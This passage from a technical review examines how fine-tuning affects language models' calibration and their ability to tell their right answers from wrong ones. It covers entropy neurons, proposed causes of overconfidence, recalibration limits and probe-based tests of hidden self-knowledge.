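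*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a small group of last-layer units called entropy neurons. These write large values into parts of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so they have little direct effect on the logits. But the large values make layer normalisation shrink the rest of the residual stream, which brings the logits closer together. If a neuron halves question 1's logits, for example, confidence falls from 0.665 to 0.506 and the answer stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2.

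*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms this mechanism. Disabling three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the cross-entropy loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without layer normalisation, disabling them changed neither entropy nor loss.

An entropy neuron scales all the options in a question together, but it can be more active on some questions than others. In principle, a change in its activity could therefore damage discrimination without changing any answers, as in the last row of the table.

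It is unclear whether fine-tuning changes confidence through these neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights. It concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion may be too strong, because the paper compared the neurons' output weights but not their activations. Changes in earlier layers could have activated the same neurons differently.

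Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tracked confidence through the model by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix after every layer. This shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. In Phi-2, a small model whose last layer is layer 31, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. Expected calibration error (ECE) kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell. The last layers therefore corrected the model's confidence after it had mostly settled on its answers. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B showed similar trends.

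Joshi and colleagues then changed the confidence directly. They averaged the directions in which the last three layers moved the residual stream, and added a small amount of that average while the model ran. In Phi-2, this lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But the method did not work on Mistral or Llama-2. The researchers also did not report AUROC, so the effect on discrimination is unknown.

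The late correction also appears outside exam questions. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) found it in three models that judged whether news articles were real or fake. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B ended with 87% accuracy and an ECE of 0.016. When the articles were rewritten in the style of other publications, its accuracy fell to about 49% on average and its ECE rose to about 0.34.

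Singh and colleagues conclude that rewriting the articles disrupts the last layers' correction of confidence. But accuracy also collapsed, so ECE would have risen even if those layers had lowered confidence as much as before. They also changed the articles, not the model. Nobody appears to have traced this correction in the same model before and after a sequence of fine-tuning steps, which would show whether training weakens it.

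Stated confidence can be changed in a similar way, but it is harder to separate from the answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a direction in the residual stream that controls the confidence a model states. Adding it raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. In these tests, the model rated its chances without solving the problems. When it solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, stronger steering also made its answers less accurate.

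## What makes a fine-tuned model confident in its wrong answers?

Wider margins raise a model's confidence without changing its answers, but that doesn't explain why training would widen the margins on questions the model gets wrong. Researchers have proposed five main explanations: training on material the model has already learned, training for too long, overwriting features learned in pretraining, forcing the model towards words it had almost ruled out, and training on human preferences. None of the experiments behind them trained a model on several domains in turn, so applying them to sequential fine-tuning means extrapolating.

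### Questions the model can already answer

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a model becomes more confident in the right answer. If the model assigns the right option a probability of 70%, its loss on that question is 0.36. At 90% the loss is 0.11, and at 99% it is 0.01. Once the model already gets a question right, training can lower the loss on it further only by raising the model's confidence.

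The argument that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibrated confidence assumes that the model can't tell apart questions with different right answers. Fine-tuning can break this assumption, because it often makes several passes over a few thousand examples, and a large model can learn to recognise each of them. The model then gets the lowest training loss by putting 100% confidence in every training answer. Some of that confidence can carry over to new questions, including ones the model gets wrong.

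*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* tested which training examples harm calibration most. The study sampled several answers from Llama3-8B to each question in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and labeled each question known or unknown based on whether those answers were correct. It then built six training sets of equal size, in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the questions were known.

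Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the share of known questions in the training data, both on OpenBookQA and on two other tests, while accuracy showed no consistent trend. Even when only one training question in five was known, calibration was worse than with unknown questions alone. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. When it trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Calibration also worsened as the share of known questions rose in Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and under both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

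Training on known questions may also leave the model worse at discrimination than training on unknown ones. After training on known questions, its average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. The two averages were further apart after training on unknown questions. AUROC after 600 steps was 0.77 with known questions and 0.85 with unknown ones. The study discusses these figures as results on out-of-domain detection, so it is unclear whether the AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones. It also gives no AUROC from before training, so known questions may have lowered discrimination or only improved it less than unknown questions did.

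The choice of questions may explain part of the effect. On a training set of known questions, the model's own answers are nearly always right, so near-certainty is the correct confidence for that set. The model may have learned that its top choice is always right and carried this over to test questions where it isn't. Ordinary training sets mix known and unknown questions, and a mixed set gave an ECE between those of the known-only and unknown-only sets. Removing known questions doesn't reliably lower ECE. Deleting 25% of them lowered it on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, but raised it on OpenBookQA.

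The study's fix, CogCalib, is a better test of the explanation. It keeps every example but penalises high confidence only on the known ones. It treats an example as known if its loss is below a threshold, which it updates as the model trains. On multiple-choice questions, this rule agreed with the slower sampling method about 99% of the time.

For Llama3-8B, CogCalib's ECE was on average 57% lower than that of standard fine-tuning. On OpenBookQA, one version reduced it from 0.112 to 0.025, with slightly higher accuracy. Applying the penalty to every example, or to the same number of examples chosen at random, lowered accuracy and gave worse calibration than CogCalib, which suggests that the known examples are the right ones to target.

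CogCalib's benefit was smaller outside the training domain. When the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA answered psychology questions, its ECE was 0.234 with standard fine-tuning and 0.095 to 0.148 with the three versions of CogCalib. The tests of CogCalib report only accuracy and ECE, so they don't show whether it preserves discrimination.

### Training for too long

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that models are best calibrated early in training. After that, accuracy improves little and overconfidence grows. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 93.0% at an early step to 93.4% at the end, but ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% and ECE from 0.024 to 0.031.

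To see which predictions changed, they trained an image classifier and divided the images into two groups by how confident an early version of it was about them. The classifier stayed confident about the high-confidence group, and its confidence about the other group gradually rose until the two were almost level. If this also happens on new images, confidence becomes much less useful for flagging likely mistakes. On training images, some of the rise is justified because the classifier has since learned their labels.

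Xie and colleagues also looked at the classifier's features, the numbers its last hidden layer produces for each image. At epoch 40 of 200, images of the same class formed only loose clusters, and ECE was high. At epoch 60, the clusters were clear, with low-confidence images near their edges, and ECE was at its lowest. By epoch 200, the clusters were compact and the low-confidence images had almost disappeared. Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base showed a similar change on SciQ. These patterns come from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, but Xie and colleagues also checked the image classifier numerically. They predicted each image's class from its distance to the centre of each cluster, and the ECE of those predictions was also lowest at epoch 60.

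Their fix, EUA-Cal, freezes a copy of the early model and uses it as an anchor for the rest of training:

Loss = cross-entropy + α × D(early, current) + β × D(cluster, current)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The first D term keeps the model's current probabilities close to the early model's, and the second keeps them close to probabilities computed from the early model's clusters. The recommended values of α and β are between 0.1 and 0.3. The table shows the ECE for Llama3-8B.

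| Training method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.172 | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| Early predictions only | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| Early clusters only | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| Both, with a late model as anchor | 0.097 | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| Both, with an early model as anchor | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

The full method changed accuracy by no more than half a point. The late anchor helped much less than the early one, which supports the claim that later training loses something useful. But the early anchor for the language models was either the pretrained model itself or a copy trained for only 5 to 15 steps, and the pretrained model was the best anchor on both ARC tests. These results may therefore show the benefit of staying close to the pretrained model more than the harm of training for too long.

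Xie and colleagues report AUROC only for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so the effect on discrimination in language models is untested. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found few significant losses in discrimination between the first and last epochs, which gives some reason to doubt that longer training does it much harm.

The choice of anchor would matter in sequential fine-tuning, because an anchor taken at the start of the second domain would preserve any overconfidence the model had learned from the first.

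### Overwriting pretrained features

In 2023, *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* had already tested the idea that fine-tuning harms calibration by damaging what the model learned in pretraining. It used RoBERTa, a small model pretrained to fill in hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, RoBERTa had an ECE of 0.039 on Wikipedia text and 0.027 to 0.075 on six other datasets. Hiding half the words raised these figures only slightly.

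The study then fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. After three epochs, the model's confidence was close to 100% on Wikipedia passages, for which the task makes no sense. Fine-tuning also made the features of text from different sources, which had been clearly different, hard to tell apart. A model whose features no longer distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text has little basis for being less confident about the unfamiliar text.

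If this is the cause, methods that preserve the pretrained features should improve calibration, especially on new kinds of text. The study compared several such methods on the Quora task and on a similar task with Twitter posts, which the model had not trained on.

| Fine-tuning method | ECE, Quora | ECE, Twitter | Accuracy, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.024 | 0.101 | 86.2% |
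| LoRA | 0.011 | 0.086 | 85.5% |
| Penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights | 0.013 | 0.080 | 85.3% |
| Mixout (randomly restores pretrained weights) | 0.012 | 0.058 | 83.7% |
| Also matching the pretrained model's hidden-word predictions | 0.009 | 0.013 | 86.5% |

The best method constrained the model's outputs and left its weights free to change. Limiting weight changes helped less and sometimes did harm. On a commonsense test, LoRA had an ECE of 0.051 on the training domain, compared with 0.014 for full fine-tuning, and its accuracy was four points lower.

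Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) gave a similar explanation for newer models in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They found that instruction tuning made Llama, Gemma and Mistral models overconfident on MMLU, and suggested that the tuning makes the models' features less diverse. They rely on a theorem from earlier work that bounds a model's calibration error on a new domain. The bound includes the term d/σ, where d is the number of features and σ is small when some features nearly duplicate others. With two features, σ is 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, so the term is 2 if they are uncorrelated and 20 if their correlation is 0.9.

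The theorem only weakly supports the explanation. Because σ can't exceed 1, the term is always at least d, which is in the thousands for a language model, while the squared error it bounds can't exceed 2. The bound therefore holds however diverse the features are, so it can't show that losing diversity causes miscalibration.

Less varied features could explain lost discrimination as well as lost calibration, since they give the model less information for telling hard questions from easy ones. But the 2023 study measured only accuracy, average confidence and ECE, so it did not test this.

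### Confident conflicts

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces forgetting to "confident conflicts", in which the model puts nearly all its probability on one token but the training text contains another. For example, the model might give 98% to "ball" and 1% to the token in the training text. Cross-entropy raises that token's logit and lowers the logit for "ball", each in proportion to the gap between its current probability and its target. The gaps are 0.99 and 0.98, so both changes are large. Diao and colleagues argue that such large updates overwrite knowledge the model uses elsewhere.

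The main difference may be where the update falls, though, rather than how large it is. In a conflict, much of the push on the logits falls on one strong prediction. Suppose the model still gives the training token 1% but spreads the other 99% evenly over 99 tokens. The loss is the same, and the overall push is about 70% as large.

In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues left out tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability. This almost eliminated forgetting, but a related version that left out the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy also reduced what the model learned. It averaged 65.6 on mathematics, compared with 69.4 for standard fine-tuning.

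Their final method therefore keeps all the tokens but weights each one by the model's entropy at that point. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, standard fine-tuning lowered its average score on three general tests from 81.1 to 76.5, while the new method lowered it only to 80.1. The two methods produced almost identical mathematics scores. Across three models, scores on the general tests fell by 3.2 to 6.0 points with standard fine-tuning and by 1.0 to 3.9 with the new method.

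These experiments measured forgetting through test scores and did not measure calibration or discrimination. It is also unclear what the explanation predicts about confidence. Standard fine-tuning drives the loss on conflicts towards zero, which makes the model nearly certain of something it had almost ruled out. But conflicts should be most common in unknown material, and in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, training on unknown material gave better calibration than training on known material.

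Weighting by entropy could also improve calibration because it should slow the growth of the model's confidence on material it already knows. If the model gives one token 95% and another 5%, the token in the training text gets only about 7% of its usual weight, even if it is the one the model favours. However, Diao and colleagues warn that the method would also protect any confident errors the model already makes.

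*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* comes closer to a test of calibration. It also links forgetting to high-loss examples, but doesn't separate conflicts from ordinary uncertainty. It proves that the loss on old tasks can rise in one training step by at most:

C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are unknown constants. The study's method, FINCH, therefore divides the learning rate by the square root of a running average of the loss. An average loss of 4 gives half the learning rate of an average loss of 1.

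Qwen3-4B learned facts about invented authors almost equally well with FINCH (83.3%) and standard fine-tuning (83.5%). Its average score on four general tests rose by 0.1 points with FINCH but fell by 9.6 with standard fine-tuning. FINCH also better preserved the calibration of the model's stated confidence, as measured by the Brier score, but accuracy also affects that score and may explain part of the advantage. On TruthfulQA, the model lost 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with standard fine-tuning.

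The proof bounds how far one step can move the log probability of any answer to an old question. Shihab and colleagues use the negative of this log probability as the nonconformity score in their coverage tests. Adding up the bounds for every step would therefore bound how far these scores can drift over a whole sequence of domains. But the constants are unknown, so the bound can't show how much drift to expect.

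### Preference training

Preference training can leave a model favouring one answer more strongly than people do, which is called preference collapse. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

They tested four preference-trained models and found ECEs from 0.142 to 0.201. This fits the explanation, but they did not check whether models with more collapse on preference pairs were also more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes another possible cause. The reward models used in reinforcement learning tend to score confident responses higher, even when they are wrong, which trains the language model to be overconfident. But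 three of the four models were trained with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, so this can't fully explain their overconfidence.

Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. In the basic version, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning, the model learns only to predict the letter of the right answer. In a second version, it also learns to predict the text of the question and is penalized for calibration error. They compared both with temperature scaling, which adjusts only the temperature.

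| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, basic version | ECE, second version | Accuracy before | Accuracy, basic version | Accuracy, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
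| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

The basic version gave the lowest ECE for all four models on new questions from the same sources. On ARC-Challenge, which the models had not trained on, temperature scaling did at least as well for two of the four.

Ordinary supervised training reduced overconfidence here, whereas training on known questions increases it. The training set must have contained many unknown questions, since the models got between 37% and 57% of similar questions wrong before this training, and that would explain the difference. The results show that supervised training can largely undo the miscalibration, but not that preference collapse caused it.

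To explain why the two versions differ, Xiao and colleagues define an accuracy threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is in what they call the calibratable regime and can in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Some calibration error must remain in a model above it, in the non-calibratable regime. If the threshold were 60%, a model with 50% accuracy could reach an ECE of zero, but one with 70% could not. They argue that preference training leaves models below the threshold and that the second version pushes them above it.

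They don't provide a way to calculate the threshold, so nobody can check which side of it a model is on. The limit also applies only to the model's own probabilities. Replacing the confidence of every answer with the model's overall accuracy would still bring the ECE to zero, but the confidences would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model can also have a low ECE without being accurate. In one test, they trained a model only to reduce calibration error, and its ECE fell almost to zero while its accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing.

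Much of the accuracy gain from the second version may be specific to the training sources. Llama's accuracy rose by 21 points on questions from those sources, but both versions scored about 80% on ARC-Challenge.

If a model strongly favours one option whether or not it is right, its discrimination should also get worse. Xiao and colleagues did not measure discrimination, but in *Know When You're Wrong*, the loss of discrimination after preference training came almost entirely from mathematics.

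### Comparing the explanations

| Proposed cause | Does it predict lost calibration? | Does it predict lost discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Known material | Yes, and ECE results support it | Yes, but the one AUROC comparison is hard to interpret |
| Training for too long | Yes, and ECE results support it | Possibly, but tests on language models are lacking |
| Overwritten features | Yes, and ECE results mostly support it | Possibly, but untested |
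| Confident conflicts | Unclear, with only indirect evidence | Unclear and untested |
| Preference training | Yes, and ECE results are consistent with it | Yes, but the evidence is mixed |

Several of these causes overlap. Once a model has learned an unknown example, that example becomes known, and further passes over it mainly raise the model's confidence. Training for too long may therefore do harm largely because most of the training set is known by then. Overwritten features and confident conflicts are also compatible explanations, since the conflicts could cause the overwriting.

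The experiments on sequential fine-tuning offer a few indirect tests. Preference training can't be necessary for the damage, because Shihab and colleagues found large coverage losses after supervised fine-tuning alone. Their results also suggest that the usual ways of limiting overwriting are not enough to prevent these losses. Coverage fell even with LoRA, and methods that keep the weights or outputs near their earlier values helped only a little.

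Evidence is mixed on whether training on material a model already knows raises its confidence. Replay should have this effect because it repeats examples the model has already learned. It worsened calibration in the Atari test, but in the language-model sequences it limited coverage loss better than the other methods.

The Pythia 1.4B run on GLUE fits the explanation better. Average coverage fell sharply after training on film reviews and on grammaticality, the two tasks where the model was most accurate at the start. Coverage was close to its target after each of the last three tasks, where the model had started at or below chance accuracy. This pattern would appear if known material raised confidence and unknown material lowered it, but six steps from a single run could also show it by chance.

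The confidence values in the training examples may affect a model's stated confidence more than any of the five causes. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, the training that improved GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence also widened the range of values the model used, with no significant change in accuracy. In the chemistry and tool-use experiment, Qwen's ranking did not collapse when the training examples stated the model's own success rate instead of near-certainty. This appears to be the only proposed cause that researchers have tested by changing it and repeating a sequence, and the sequence had only two domains.

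## Is the model's self-knowledge erased or only hidden?

By the end of the chemistry and tool-use experiment, Qwen stated a confidence of almost exactly 1 for every tool-use answer. Either training had erased the information that separated its right answers from its wrong ones, or that information was still in the model but no longer affected its stated confidence.

Researchers can test whether self-knowledge is erased or only hidden by measuring the model's confidence in another way. Suppose a model states 100% confidence in every answer, but when asked each question ten times, it gives the same answer about nine times on questions it gets right and about six times on questions it gets wrong. The information survives, because agreement between replies still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A probe trained on the model's internal activity might also find it.

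The probe test needs a baseline from before fine-tuning. If a probe's AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.65, much of the information is gone, even though 0.65 is better than chance. A failed probe doesn't prove the information is gone, because another method might still find it.

If the model's self-knowledge is only hidden, a developer can recover it by changing how they measure confidence. If training has erased it, they need to train the model further or use an outside check on its answers.

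### Why recalibration can't restore the ranking

Recalibration replaces each confidence value p with a new value f(p). If f is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of answers by confidence, including ties. AUROC depends only on how the confidence of right answers compares with that of wrong ones, so it can't change.

For example, suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.99 and 0.97, and a wrong one has 0.98. The AUROC is 0.5, because one of the two right answers has a higher confidence than the wrong one. Mapping the three values to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 makes the model less confident, but the AUROC is still 0.5.

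Rabanser and Papernot express the limit in terms of which answers a model keeps. If a model is right 80% of the time and ranks its answers perfectly by confidence, it can keep the top 80% without a mistake. If it keeps 90%, its accuracy on them is 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. A strictly increasing adjustment to the confidence scores doesn't change the ranking, so a model that ranks its answers poorly keeps the same ones at any given percentage and gets no closer to these figures.

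For example, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, recalibrated Olmo 3 7B's confidence on trivia questions with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. ECE fell from 0.069 to below 0.02, while AUROC stayed at 0.884. Flat stretches of the curve can change AUROC slightly by creating new ties, but any change here was too small to show.

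Some adjustments can change the ranking because they use more than the confidence value:

- Separate adjustments for each domain can change the overall AUROC. If a model gives medical answers 0.9 and legal answers 0.7 but is right more often on law, the adjustments can move the legal answers to the top. The AUROC within each domain stays the same.
- Temperature scaling uses the logits of all the options, so it can reorder questions with three or more options. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) tested 523 image classifiers and found that temperature scaling improved AUROC in most cases.
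- Logit normalisation, proposed in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), subtracts the average logit from each option's logit and divides the results by their overall size. This removes differences in scale between questions.

Logit normalisation can recover hidden information in a simple case. In the earlier example with two three-option questions, multiplying the second question's logits by 10 raised the confidence of its wrong answer to 0.876, above the 0.665 for the first question's right answer. Dividing each question's logits by the square root of their sum of squares gives top values of 0.71 for the right answer and 0.66 for the wrong one, which restores the correct order. But if training instead adds 3 to the wrong answer's logit, its normalised value is 0.81 and the order stays wrong.

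### Lost accuracy that came back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, asked a similar question about accuracy. They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

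Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model had lost the facts by retraining it on half of the questions about the first group and testing it on the other half. Its accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this within the first 150 steps, and to 96% when they did it at the end of the second task. The retraining didn't include the facts in the test, so the model must have kept them. They call this apparent loss "spurious forgetting".

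Recovery can require very little data. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed its identity lowered its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. Then training it on refusals to ten harmful requests raised the score back to about 99%.

Confidence may not recover in the same way, and if it did, the recovery would be harder to interpret. The birthday test works because nobody can infer one person's birthday from another's, but a model can partly predict from the topic whether its answer is right. A model retrained on its own medical mistakes could learn that it does well on anatomy and badly on drug doses. Its AUROC would then rise on new questions even if none of its earlier self-knowledge had survived.

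Training also changes which questions a model can answer, whereas it doesn't change a fact such as a person's birthday. If a model kept a perfect record of which questions it could answer before training, its confidence would be wrong about everything it had learned or forgotten since.

### Signals that survive fine-tuning

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that fine-tuning leaves a model's self-knowledge intact and damages only its ability to express it. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the model was much more likely to make up answers to unanswerable questions. Just 60 steps of training on when to say "I don't know" reversed much of this change.

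A probe trained on the original model to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones still had a high AUROC on the fine-tuned model without retraining. This held for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The result is good evidence that a useful signal survived, but not that the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Shi and colleagues ran the probe test on FalseQA, which contains questions with false premises. Whether a premise is false depends on the question, not on what the model knows. A model could recognise every such question and still be unable to tell which of its answers to ordinary questions are wrong.

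The same limit applies to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which used probes to separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones that look alarming. Probes trained on four base models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on those models. When the same probes were applied unchanged to distilled versions of the models, which had learned from another model's outputs, the AUROCs changed by at most 0.011. Probes trained on the distilled models did better still, so testing only the old probes would have understated how much information the distilled models contained.

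Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly, and compared models with and without extra training in reasoning. The probe's accuracy was 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero, whose extra training was reinforcement learning alone, and 54.5% for the model it started from. They concluded that this kind of training had removed some of the uncertainty information.

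The probe figures can't support that conclusion. The 34.4% and 54.5% are also the two models' accuracies on the trivia questions, and nine of the ten published probe results match the model's accuracy in this way. Either the table lists the wrong numbers or the probes labelled every answer as right. Labelling all of DeepMath-Zero's answers as wrong would have given an accuracy of about 66%.

### Questions whose answers changed

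Wang and colleagues tested whether confidence estimates stay accurate as a model's knowledge changes. They trained confidence estimators on early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, then tested them on later checkpoints. Each estimator was a LoRA adapter that made the model rate an answer from 0 to 9.

A high AUROC across all questions wouldn't show that a model's confidence had kept up with changes in which questions it gets right, because each checkpoint still gets right most of the questions the previous one did. When an early checkpoint's confidence scores for its own answers were reused unchanged for later checkpoints, AUROC on trivia questions was still between 0.83 and 0.85.

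A "knowledge contrast set" contains questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. An estimator that relies only on how hard a question looks gives both checkpoints the same confidence, so it scores 0.5. To score higher, an estimator has to give more confidence to the checkpoint that is right.

Exactly one of the two answers is right on each of these questions, so Wang and colleagues adjust the two confidences, p₁ and p₂, to add up to 1:

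Adjusted p₁ = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

If the two checkpoints have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the adjusted values are about 0.86 and 0.14.

The table shows results for Marin 8B on *Jeopardy!* questions. The last column is the share of changed questions on which the right answer had the higher confidence. It gives equal weight to questions the model learned to answer and questions it stopped getting right.

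| Source of confidence | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, changed questions | Right answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favouring the later checkpoint | 0.549 | 0.735 | 50% |
| Self-consistency | 0.886 | 0.760 | 67% |
| Estimator trained on early checkpoints | 0.834 | 0.759 | 70% |
| Estimator trained on the tested checkpoints (the "oracle") | 0.890 | 0.825 | 73% |

Self-consistency is the total probability of the model's most likely answer across different wordings. It scored almost as high as the oracle on all questions (0.886 against 0.890) but well below it on the changed ones (0.760 against 0.825). The oracle's score shows that the model contained information about its new knowledge that self-consistency did not capture.

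Even 0.760 is only slightly better than always favouring the later checkpoint, which gives 0.735 because later checkpoints were right on about three-quarters of the changed questions. In the last column, which removes this advantage, the estimator trained on early checkpoints did slightly better than self-consistency.

A further test shows why a failed probe doesn't prove that information is gone. For Olmo 3 7B, an estimator trained on a checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining scored 0.870 on the final model's trivia answers, close to the 0.885 of an estimator trained on the final model itself. The final model's estimator scored only 0.671 on the early checkpoint, even though the information was there: the checkpoint's own estimator scored 0.860. The final model's estimator had apparently relied on features that didn't exist yet at the early checkpoint.

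These checkpoints all came from pretraining, when a model learns from broad text and mostly gains knowledge. Marin's accuracy on the *Jeopardy!* questions rose from 79% to 86% over the six checkpoints. Fine-tuning on one narrow domain after another could change confidence quite differently, so the study offers a way to test for calibration forgetting but no evidence about it.

### What a trained estimator learns

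An estimator can predict a model's mistakes without using any knowledge the model has of itself. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering, the probability they would give to the right option, and tested them on topics not used in training. The correlation between predicted and actual probability rose from 0.04 to 0.73, although part of the gain may come from reading the prediction with a probe instead of asking the model for a number.

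The models' predictions tracked accuracy when the test questions were similar to the training questions, but tracked output consistency, a measure of how strongly the model favours one option, more closely when they were less similar. On arithmetic, where the test and training questions were similar, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical topics it hadn't trained on, they had a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency when they were tested on medicine or general science.

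Consistency and accuracy usually go together, but a model that is sure of a wrong answer is consistent and inaccurate. If it assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the right option has only a 1% chance. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because a firmly held false belief looks the same as a true one.

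Fine-tuning can make a model much more certain of its wrong answers. If it does, there may be no self-knowledge left for a general-purpose estimator to detect. An estimator trained on questions from the same domain could still do well, but perhaps only because it had learned which topics the model tends to get wrong.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* gives more support to the idea that the information is hidden. It compared the confidence Llama-3.1-8B stated with how widely the model spread its probability over the answer options in a separate attempt. The two measures already agreed better than chance in the pretrained model, and more closely after instruction tuning and LoRA training.

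In the same study, training the model on a game in which it could either answer a question or pass it on also made its stated confidence more reliable, even though it never had to give a number during that training. Afterward, simple probes could recover more information about uncertainty from the model's activations. Changing those activations along certain directions altered the stated confidence but mostly didn't affect accuracy. These results are consistent with the model having the information before it learned to report it.

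However, the study compared stated confidence with the model's uncertainty, not with whether its answers were right. A model that gives a wrong answer with low uncertainty and reports high confidence would do well on this test. The training was also designed to improve confidence reports, so the study doesn't show what happens to the information during training on law or medicine.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) question how much self-knowledge models have to lose. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each problem in six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Differences in confidence between models barely predicted which would do better.

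A model's confidence could therefore have a good AUROC just because it reflects how hard questions are for language models in general. That knowledge might survive fine-tuning even if the model's knowledge of its own abilities did not. However, Moran and Whiting used only yes-or-no answers, which may miss finer differences.

The models' reasoning about their confidence also contained information that they didn't use in their yes-or-no answers. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that looked at surface features of that reasoning predicted success better than the answers did.

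### Equal accuracy, unequal self-knowledge

Two models can be about equally accurate but differ in how well their confidence identifies their mistakes. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four models on 5,000 trivia questions, using average token probability as confidence and AUROC to measure how well it identified mistakes. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 56.0% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 58.4% and 0.833 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

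Cacioli also measured how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right can be removed by knowing the model's confidence. The measure is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it identifies every mistake. It was 0.206 for Mistral and 0.263 for Llama, and the margins of error didn't overlap. The gap was wider on a second set of questions, with 0.085 for Mistral and 0.157 for Llama.

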